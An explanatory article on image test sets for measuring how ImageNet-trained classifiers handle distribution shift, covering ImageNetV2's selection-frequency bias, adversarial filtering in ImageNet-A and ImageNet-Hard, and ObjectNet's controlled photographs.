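# Image test sets for evaluating how vision classifiers handle distribution shift

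## What a shifted test set measures

An image classifier is a program that identifies what a picture shows from a fixed list of classes. Researchers train it on labelled photographs and then score it on a standard test set of other photographs gathered in the same way. A good score is evidence that the classifier can handle more pictures of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a chair photographed from the top of a ladder or drawn in charcoal. To test this, researchers build shifted test sets, which keep the task and the labels but use a different kind of picture.

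### ImageNet and how accuracy is counted

ImageNet started as an attempt to illustrate most English nouns with photographs from the web, and by 2014 the full collection held about 14 million. Researchers usually use the name for a smaller set from a yearly competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built this set in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). The organisers withheld the labels of a further 100,000 test images, so most published scores are for the validation images, which serve as the standard test set in most work on distribution shift.

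The organisers collected images for each class by entering its name and synonyms into image search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each image contained the object. The photographs therefore show objects the way people like to photograph and post them. Each photograph has only one label, usually the search term used to find it, even if it shows several objects.

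For every picture, a classifier outputs 1,000 numbers, one per class, normally scaled to add up to 1. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures on which the labelled class has the largest number. Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the labelled class has one of the five largest numbers. Russakovsky and colleagues adopted it because each picture has only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the picture doesn't show which of the two the label refers to. A classifier that puts apple first and strawberry second fails on top-1 and passes on top-5. In the competition, the two measures ranked the entries in the same order. Top-1 has since become the usual choice, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe it as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

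### Covariate shift and its neighbours

If X is a picture and Y is its correct label, P(X) describes which pictures occur and how often, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the picture. A distribution shift is any difference in these between the training images and the test images. The kind that matters here is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a simple example in which the training set consists of photographs of cats and dogs and the test set consists of cartoons of them.

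When a chair is photographed from directly above, the seat hides the legs and the outline becomes nearly square. A pencil drawing keeps the outline but loses the wood grain, the colour and usually the room. A stylised photograph also keeps the outline, but an algorithm covers every surface with another texture, such as the brushstrokes of a painting. Blur keeps the colours and the rough shape but removes the fine edges and the grain. The correct label is "chair" in all four images, so P(Y|X) has not changed, but each image contains different clues.

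A change in the images would do no harm to a classifier that had learned P(Y|X) itself, as long as P(Y|X) stayed the same. But a trained classifier has only an approximation, fitted to its training pictures, and it can rely on clues that happen to work for those pictures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background predicts the label quite well. A classifier that relied on the background will mislabel a tortoise in the water.

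Two other changes are easy to confuse with this one. The first is label shift, in which class frequencies change but the images within each class look the same as before. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, whereas the world has many more chairs than harpsichords. A classifier that is worse at recognizing chairs than other objects will lose accuracy on a test set with a larger share of chairs, even if every chair in it looks ordinary.

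The other change is the appearance of classes that the classifier was not trained on. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this semantic shift and give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. None of the classifier's labels fits, so it should reject the picture. Researchers therefore score this task by how well a model separates known classes from unknown ones, not by accuracy. Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, use it for distorted photographs of familiar classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unknown classes, uses it only for those classes, so a blurry photograph of a dog counts as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class.

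P(Y|X) also depends on what people agree to call things. The annotators who relabelled ImageNet for Volkov and colleagues repeatedly faced questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a toy. We can assume that blurring a photograph leaves its label unchanged until the blur hides the object, but someone had to make a rule for labelling toys, sculptures and logos.

### Matching the classes

The basic result from a shifted test set is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on the standard test set minus accuracy on the shifted one. The gap is only meaningful if both accuracies are measured on the same classes, and the two sets often have different classes. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes match a class in ImageNet, so the proper baseline is ImageNet accuracy on those 113.

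Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores 80% over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 76% over the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, and 45% on the ObjectNet images of those 113 classes.

| Comparison | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 113 shared classes on both sides | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes against the 113 | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
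| All 1,000 ImageNet classes against all 313 | 80% | 17% | 63 points |

Only the first row is a fair comparison. The second row adds four points to the gap because the shared classes are harder than average. Barbu and colleagues report that this is slightly true of the actual 113. If the shared classes had been easy ones, with a standard accuracy of 90%, the second row would have understated the gap, showing 35 points instead of 45. The third row is mostly an artefact. Only 18,574 of ObjectNet's 50,000 images belong to shared classes, and an ImageNet classifier has no correct label for the rest, so even a perfect one could not score above 37% on the whole set.

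Matching class names is not always enough. ImageNet has folding chairs and rocking chairs but no plain "chair", so someone has to decide which answers count as correct. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, including "chair", and averaged a model's probabilities over the members of each. The mix of classes also matters, since accuracy on a test set with 200 chairs and 20 teapots depends mostly on the chairs. When *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared models on a test set with 200 classes of uneven size, it sampled ImageNet to the same proportions. And if a classifier may choose only among the shared classes on one test, which makes guessing easier, it has to be limited to the same classes on the other.

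Even a correctly measured gap can mislead when it is used to rank models. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has a much smaller gap, but the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images. They therefore propose measuring effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted set beyond what a model's standard accuracy would predict.

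### Where the images come from

Taori and colleagues also drew the distinction that most of the field now uses between natural shifts, which use unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, which alter existing ones. Images that a renderer or an image generator makes from scratch fit best in the synthetic category. Synthetic shifts are useful because their makers can define them exactly and apply them to any photograph, but most changes in a classifier's inputs during use will be ones that nobody defined.

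The simplest way to make a natural shift is to collect new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing models still fell by 11 to 14%. This method controls the classes, the sources and the labelling procedure, but not what each photograph looks like, so the test alone does not show why accuracy fell.

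Staging the photographs controls some of the ways they vary. Barbu and colleagues told each worker which object to photograph, how to turn it, where to put it and where to hold the camera, all chosen at random. A chair was then as likely to appear upside down on a bed as at a table. They could not control which chair the worker owned or the light in the room.

Existing art is a third source of shifted images. Wang and colleagues gathered sketch-like images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 50 for each. People who collect such images choose the class and roughly the medium, but the artists have already chosen everything else. A cartoonist who draws a chair may drop the texture, exaggerate the legs and leave out the room all at once, so we can't tell from a classifier's accuracy on such drawings how much each change affected it.

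Altering photographs gives the tightest control, because the same picture exists with and without the change. The class, pose and background are identical, so any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration. Researchers have to test separately whether enough of the object is left to recognise and whether the alteration resembles anything outside the laboratory.

With a 3D renderer, the maker of a test set can precisely adjust the camera angle and lighting while keeping everything else fixed, but has less control over how realistic the images look. Dive into Deep Learning describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars that worked well on images from a game engine but failed in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned that texture. The same mismatch can distort the results when a classifier is trained on photographs and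 tested on renderings. Image generators produce more realistic pictures, but the maker controls only the request and has to check that each picture contains what was requested.

### Wrong labels and impossible images

A low score on any of these sets has at least three possible causes: the classifier failed, the label is wrong, or nobody could have recognised the object. For this reason, Taori and colleagues used only natural shifts whose images people had reviewed. If all the labels are right and the objects recognisable, an ideal classifier has essentially no accuracy gap between the original and shifted test sets, so any gap a real classifier has is due to the classifier.

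ImageNet's builders thought their labels were nearly perfect. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. Much of the difference is probably because confirming a given label is easier than choosing one from scratch. It is easier to agree that a picture shows a Saharan horned viper than to notice, unprompted, that it is an American sidewinder. Even careful relabellings disagree with each other, though. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that Volkov and colleagues' relabelling and an earlier one agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

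Label errors are especially common among the images that classifiers get wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 validation images that a group of 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

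Label errors cancel out of the accuracy gap only if they are equally common in both test sets. If 5% of the labels in the standard set were wrong and 15% in the shifted one, a perfect classifier would show a gap of ten points. Volkov and colleagues tried to estimate the error rates of several ImageNet offshoots by looking for images on which two quite different models agree with each other and disagree with the label. They then subtracted the rate at which such agreement was mistaken on ImageNet itself. Their estimates ranged from about 1.5% of the images in ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, to nearly 6% in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a classifier had got them wrong. They present these as lower bounds, which assumes that the two models are no more prone to shared mistakes on the shifted images than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for pictures selected to fool a model. Still,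 when Guo had one person label a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing the original labels, the error rate was higher, at 10%.

Even when the labels are correct, a classifier can fail because an image is too hard to recognize, so its accuracy needs to be compared with that of people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people on all 1,000 classes and tested them on ImageNet and on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected. The people did about equally well on both. On the 590 classes of objects, which exclude animals and the like, they beat the best model of the time by 4% on the old images and by 10% on the new ones. The drop in accuracy on the new photographs therefore comes from the models and not simply from harder images.

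Li and colleagues distorted photographs in six ways and set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a common classifier would do no better than guess. To show that the pictures still held usable information, they trained a large model on the distortions themselves. On the hardest of the six, which covers the photograph with stickers, its accuracy averaged over all levels rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. The task is therefore possible, but the third of images that the model still got wrong may well include some that nothing could classify. Human accuracy isn't an upper limit either. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds, and the best model was far more accurate on the sticker images than the best person.

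## New photographs from the web: ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A

Someone who builds a test set from ordinary web photographs can choose only which photographs to keep, not their camera angle or background. This selection largely determines how hard the test is. ImageNetV2's photographs were chosen by how many people agreed with the label, while ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a particular classifier got wrong.

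### Repeating ImageNet's collection

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 from new photographs, collected in the same way as ImageNet's, to check whether models had overfit to the test set. For almost a decade, researchers had chosen between models by their scores on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so the best scores might have reflected a good fit to those particular images more than an ability to recognise objects.

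The researchers modelled ImageNetV2 on ImageNet's validation set rather than its training set because nearly all the validation images come from Flickr. For each class, they searched Flickr for the class name and its synonyms and took up to 100 photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012. Photographs from ImageNet's own collection period would have been a closer match in time, but ImageNet's builders might already have used the good ones. The researchers sorted results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order may depend on a classifier trained on ImageNet and so favour photographs that are easy to classify. Where a class had too few good results, they searched a longer period or translated the search terms. They found 208,145 candidates in total.

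Many candidates were blurry or had nothing to do with the class, so Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as ImageNet's builders had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and selected every one that showed an object of a given class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share of them who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid included a few original validation images, so the same workers rated both old and new images.

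Selection frequencies varied a lot between classes. Workers nearly always accepted the original images of African elephants, but many thought "nail" meant a fingernail, when in ImageNet it means the metal fastener. The researchers therefore matched selection frequencies separately for each class. They sorted each class's original images into five bins by selection frequency, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and drew ten new photographs in the same proportions. If half of the original images were in the top bin, five of the ten new ones also came from that bin.

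They also removed near-duplicates, both of ImageNet images and within the new set, which had many similar shots of gymnasts on the horizontal bar from the 2012 Olympics. They then looked at every photograph themselves and replaced the bad ones, repeating this for 33 rounds until nothing needed changing. They finished before running any classifier on the set. The final set has 10,000 photographs, ten per class, with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images.

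Despite this care, classifiers lost about 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, which moves a score by only about one point on a set of 10,000 images.

The ranking of the models, however, hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new ones. Researchers had chosen the later models after many more evaluations on the validation set, so overfitting should have made those models lose more accuracy than the early ones, but they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause and that the new photographs were probably a little harder. They could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the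 same amount.

To see how much the selection rule mattered, they drew two further sets from the same candidates.

| Variant | Photographs chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Ten with the same mix of selection frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Ten with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
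| TopImages | The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three variants come from the same website and period, and the researchers checked all the labels by hand. Yet average accuracy is 14 points higher on the easiest variant than on the hardest, a gap about as large as the range among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet that they tested. An ImageNetV2 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which variant it refers to. Papers that say only "ImageNetV2" usually mean MatchedFrequency.

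If a higher selection frequency makes photographs easier, models should have done slightly better on MatchedFrequency than on the original images, but they did much worse.

### Why ten votes are not enough

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical explanation. The relevant quantity is the share of all possible workers who would select a photograph, and ten votes estimate it only roughly. For any given photograph, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the errors no longer cancel out when researchers choose photographs based on these estimates.

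A made-up example shows why. Suppose every photograph is either clear, in which case 90% of workers would select it, or unclear, in which case 60% would. ImageNet's builders have already thrown out many unclear photographs, so 80% of theirs are clear, compared with 20% of the new Flickr candidates. There are 45 ways to pick eight workers out of ten, so the probability that exactly eight out of ten select a photograph is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.19 if it is clear and 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.12 if it is unclear.

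| Starting from | Clear, with 8 votes | Unclear, with 8 votes | Share of all workers who would select these photographs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| 1,000 Flickr candidates | 39 | 97 | 69% |

Among images with a measured selection frequency of 0.8, most from ImageNet are clear photographs that scored slightly low by chance, while most from Flickr are unclear photographs that scored high by chance. A researcher who replaces the ImageNet images with the Flickr ones, believing them equally recognisable, ends up with a harder test set.

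Engstrom and colleagues also calculated how quickly extra votes reduce the problem. In their simplified model, the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1. The candidates follow Beta(α, β), and the ImageNet images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which gives more weight to high frequencies. If researchers match the two using n votes per photograph, a fraction n / (n + α + β) of the new set has ImageNet's distribution, as intended, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2, the intended fraction is 10/14, or 71%, for ten votes and 91% for forty. No finite number of votes raises it to 100%.

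Comparing the averages of 0.73 and 0.71 could not reveal the error, because the 0.73 was calculated from the same votes used to choose the new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If you flip every fair coin ten times and keep only those that land heads each time, you can't tell them from trick coins until you flip them again.

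So the team collected new votes, about 40 for each image. The original images now had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team admitted only workers with good records. ImageNetV2 had seemed two points easier to recognise than the original images under the earlier votes, but was almost five points harder under the new ones. The bias also showed up in the original votes. When the team repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes per photograph, the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes cause the loss.

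They then estimated how models would do on ImageNetV2 if its selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the photographs using the new votes, without correcting for noise, cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes still give a noisy estimate, so some of the same bias remains. Correcting for it with the jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by recalculating the result with one vote left out at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller model of the true selection frequencies gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

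The correction also weakens part of the case against overfitting. After it, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet corresponds to 1.01 points on ImageNetV2, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so later models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than early ones. Overfitting would predict that later models lose more, but the corrected results don't clearly show that either.

The figure of 3.6 depends on assumptions about how the true frequencies are distributed, although it changed little when the team varied those assumptions. The true remaining drop may be even smaller, because the model doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others regardless of the photograph. The original images also had to pass two groups of workers, those who first approved them and those who rated them years later, while the new photographs had to pass only the later group.

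### How people do on the same photographs

Shankar and colleagues showed that people do about equally well on both sets, so the drop is still a weakness in the classifiers even if its source is known. This makes their study the best reply to the statistical objection, although they designed it for a broader purpose.

The five people tested also co-wrote the paper. They practised on other validation images and wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart, with entries for 431 classes. Each then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together, and could consult 100 example images of every class. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label that reviewers had accepted for the image, so either "desk" or "keyboard" could be correct for a photograph of a keyboard on a desk.

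By this measure, a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 84.2% on ImageNet and 75.7% on ImageNetV2, a gap of 8.4 points before rounding. The five people's gaps ranged from −0.5 to 0.9 points. High accuracy on ImageNet does not fully explain why their gaps were smaller, because the least accurate person scored 91.9% there, below the 95.5% of the best model, which was trained on a billion Instagram images. On ImageNetV2, the same person scored 91.1% and the model scored 89.6%.

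Three of the five participants had seen the test images while helping to review the labels, though they took a six-month break before being tested. The two who had never seen the images had gaps of 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. With 1,000 images from each set, chance alone could shift one person's gap by almost two points. The results are therefore consistent with a small drop in human accuracy, but not with one as large as the ResNet-50's.

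This result is compatible with the finding that workers select ImageNetV2 photographs less often. Those workers were clicking through grids of 48 photographs for small payments, and a trained person who looks for half a minute may well recognise a photograph that one in five of them skips. Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 comes from photographs that are slightly less obvious than ImageNet's, which reduces the accuracy of classifiers much more than that of careful people.

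### ImageNet-A and the classifier as filter

ImageNetV2 was unintentionally harder than ImageNet. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) set out to make a test as hard as they could without altering any photographs. They used adversarial filtering: they ran a chosen model on a large pool of images and kept only those it misclassified.

ImageNet-A covers 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two of them would be an obvious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier's weaknesses than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The photographs come from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife.

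The researchers filtered the photographs by running two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each one. They removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly. They also removed near misses, where either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To stop a few common mistakes from dominating, they then kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx. Graduate students picked clear photographs of a single class from what was left.

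The dragonfly class in ImageNet-A started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 photographs.

Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on ImageNet's own images of these 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on it. Guo found label errors in 10% of a sample of the set. If that rate is right, wrong labels alone could account for most of people's errors.

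Classifiers made some of the mistakes because they had learned to associate objects with their usual surroundings. They predicted a hummingbird when only a hummingbird feeder was present, a shovel when there was only snow, and a capuchin monkey when there were only leafy branches. Across frames of a swimming alligator, their predictions switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

Networks that had not been used to filter the photographs also misclassified them, so Hendrycks and colleagues argue that classifiers share weaknesses. A ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch scored 2.2%. Altering its training images, for example by pasting a piece of one photograph into another, raised this to 7.3% at most, and pretraining on about ten times as many images raised it to 11.4%. Among newer designs, the best convolutional network they highlight scored 22.4%, and a vision transformer, which processes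 an image as a sequence of patches, scored 28.2%. The researchers concluded that better architectures were a promising way to improve robustness.

### Why the accuracy plot bends

Taori and colleagues later compared a much larger collection of models and found a sharp bend in the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet-A and accuracy on ImageNet images of the same classes. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 stayed close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, where no classifier chose the photographs, the corresponding gain is about 1.1 points.

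The filter itself can produce such a bend. If the ResNet-50 gets 90 of 100 candidate photographs right, the filter keeps the other ten. A weaker network that gets 80 right, all among the ResNet-50's 90, gets none of those ten. A stronger network that gets 95 right, including the same 90, gets five of the ten. Its lead over the ResNet-50 grows from five points on the candidates to 50 on the filtered set.

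Real networks overlap less neatly, but the effect still appears because they agree enough about which photographs are easy. In the dragonfly class, the filter kept 11% of the photographs, which would magnify differences about ninefold. That is close to the slope in the plot, although later selection steps also affect the slope.

A score near zero on a new, adversarially filtered set mostly shows that the model is no better than the one used to filter it. It doesn't show that the photographs will stay hard, and Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce harder distribution shifts. They cite the earlier example of SWAG, a text-based test of common-sense reasoning whose questions were filtered against existing language models. When SWAG was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored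 86%.

The bend also affects how to interpret newer architectures' gains on ImageNet-A. A network slightly better than a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs should gain many points there even if it is no more robust than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. The gains are real, but their size depends partly on which model was used to filter the images.

Some of the difficulty also comes from objects filling too little of the frame, rather than from unusual objects or misleading backgrounds. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) enlarged each ImageNet-A photograph and cropped it to the centre before passing it to a ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to 14.6%. A model can therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by focusing on the middle of the picture, an ability the set wasn't designed to test.

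### ImageNet-Hard and a stronger filter

Taesiri and colleagues then repeated the adversarial filtering with a stronger model and tried to rule out framing as a cause of failure. They used a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a huge collection of web images and captions. They showed it 324 versions of each picture, resized to 36 sizes and cropped at nine positions, and kept the picture only if CLIP got every version wrong. They drew the pictures from ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, as well as ObjectNet's staged photographs, two collections of sketches and other renditions, and distorted copies of ImageNet images.

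CLIP failed on 13,925 pictures. A strong model's failures include many pictures that are mislabelled or that nobody could recognise, so the team had to clean the set. They removed pictures that showed nothing useful, such as an all-black square labelled "great white shark", pictures whose labels student annotators rejected, and some pictures from overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". This removed about a fifth of the pictures and left 10,980.

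The reported scores for four models show how strongly the filter affects a ranking. The columns cover different classes, so the useful comparison is between models within a column.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (filter: ResNet-50) | ImageNet-Hard (filter: CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
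| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |

The last three models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, CLIP is far ahead and the ResNet-50 comes last, behind AlexNet, a 2012 network that is much worse at recognising ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-Hard, CLIP comes last, also behind AlexNet. In both cases, the lowest-scoring model is of the same kind as the one used to filter the images.

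Models similar to the CLIP model used as the filter are also at a disadvantage. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored 2.0% on ImageNet-Hard, and all 68 models that the team tested from OpenCLIP, an open-source family built on the same method, scored below 16%. ImageNet-Hard is therefore poorly suited to judging whether CLIP-like models are more robust than others, but it is still useful for finding pictures they get wrong.

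The best model, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. It takes 800 × 800 pixel images, while most of the others take 224 × 224, and models with higher input resolution generally did better. Even after the cleaning, Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are noisy, so a classifier that named every object correctly might score about 85%.

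## Photographs with controlled or recorded viewpoint, background and place

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A contain photographs that people took for their own reasons, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier failed on one because of the camera angle, the room or the object itself. To separate these causes, researchers can tell people how to take each photograph, sort existing photographs by recorded details such as country and camera, or pay annotators to describe how each photograph differs from a typical one.

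### ObjectNet as a controlled experiment

In web photographs, chairs usually stand upright and plates are usually in kitchens, so a classifier can use an object's orientation or the room as a clue. ObjectNet weakens these clues because Barbu and colleagues assigned the room, object rotation and camera angle at random.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a list of ten objects and picked one they had at home. Their phones showed a description of one to four words but no picture, because a picture of a chair, for example, might have led them to look for that particular kind. Only forks and spoons came with a rough sketch. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, then turned from the object's usual position to the required one. The worker took the object to a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom, lined it up with the box on the camera screen, and photographed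 it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. Workers could match the 50 possible rotations to within about 20 degrees, much less exactly than a 3D renderer could.

The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. About 23% of the photographs showed a picture of the object on a screen, and 20% came from workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds. Another 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Reviewers rejected a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules, to avoid discarding hard ones.

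Rejecting photographs after assigning the settings at random can bring some of the bias back. If workers failed more often at awkward poses, the remaining photographs include too few of those poses, and Barbu and colleagues expect the true rotations to be less even than the ones they requested. The choice of objects also limits ObjectNet. They started with 420 household objects and ended with 313, leaving out anything fixed, dangerous, alive or rare, such as beds, fire alarms, plants and golf clubs.

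ObjectNet has no training set, and Barbu and colleagues' licence forbids using its images to tune the parameters of any model. A model tuned on some of the photographs could learn the quirks of the collection and do well on the rest without getting better at recognising objects in general. Each image has a red border to help people keep it out of training sets, and testers must remove this border before running a classifier. The documentation describes the border as one pixel wide, but it is two pixels wide in the original files, so following the description leaves a red frame around every image.

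### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 shared classes, top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Newer models did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same. In a preliminary test, seven people who listed the objects in each scene scored about 95%. They mostly failed on unusual examples of an object and on angles that hid its shape.

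ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than the three controlled properties. Workers took its photographs indoors, with phones, using whatever version of the object they owned. The most direct way to measure the effect of the controls would be to have the same workers take a second set of photographs without instructions. Barbu and colleagues instead offered two indirect arguments that the controls cause most of the drop in accuracy.

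The first compares settings within ObjectNet. For each class, it separately ranks rooms, rotations and viewpoints by the accuracy of a ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, and then averages over the classes. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. With only the better settings included, accuracy returned most of the way to its usual level on ImageNet.

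This calculation probably exaggerates the effects, because the room with the highest accuracy for a class gets there partly by chance. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or about 41 per room. At the ResNet-152's overall accuracy of about 29%, chance alone shifts the result for 41 photographs by about seven points in either direction. Even if the room made no difference, the best of four rooms would typically beat the worst by more than ten points. As with ImageNetV2, the bias comes from selecting on a noisy measurement. Choosing the best settings on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would avoid it.

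For the second argument, Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They retrained only the ResNet-152's last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores.

| ObjectNet training images per class | Accuracy on the shared classes | Accuracy on all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 (half of the set) | 50% | 31% |

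An earlier survey found that eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across eleven other datasets, compared with ten points here. The smaller gain is good evidence against explanations such as the colours of phone cameras, which a retrained last layer might soon learn to correct for. However, it could have causes other than rotation, viewpoint and background. For example, if the object is small and surrounded by other things, the features going into the last layer may come mostly from those things, and retraining that layer would not help much either.

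### How much of the drop survives a closer look

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that surrounding objects caused much of the classifiers' difficulty with ObjectNet. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show a scene with several, so the classifiers had to find the right object as well as recognise it. Barbu and colleagues had described the ObjectNet photographs as easy in this respect, with objects near the centre, rarely covered, and often with little clutter behind them.

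To test this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave six classifiers only the contents of these boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points compared with the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

However, Borji's scores for the whole photographs were lower than those that Barbu and colleagues had published, which makes his gain look larger. He did not have their code, and he suspected that they had averaged predictions over several altered copies of each image. Relative to their published scores, using boxes recovered only 10 to 15 points, leaving roughly 25 to 35 points of the original drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), a fuller version of the study, also estimates that in the best case, where boxes add 30 points to the highest published scores, a gap of at least 15 points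 would remain. Both estimates compare cropped ObjectNet photographs with uncropped ImageNet ones. Cropping would probably help on ImageNet too, so the gap may be larger when both sets are cropped.

The top-5 results are some evidence against the clutter explanation. Clutter should reduce top-5 accuracy less than top-1 accuracy, because the labelled object can be any of the five answers, but both fell by about the same amount. Borji replied that all five answers might name other objects in the scene. He could not check how often this happened, because nobody had listed all the objects in ObjectNet's photographs.

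Borji also questioned some of the labels. While drawing the boxes, he found a wrongly labelled pillow, skirt and tray, and a container that he could identify as pet food only by reading the packaging. Some classes are hard to tell apart, such as envelopes and letters, or padlocks and combination locks. He called this part of his analysis somewhat anecdotal and did not count the cases, so it gives no estimate of how much they contributed to the drop.

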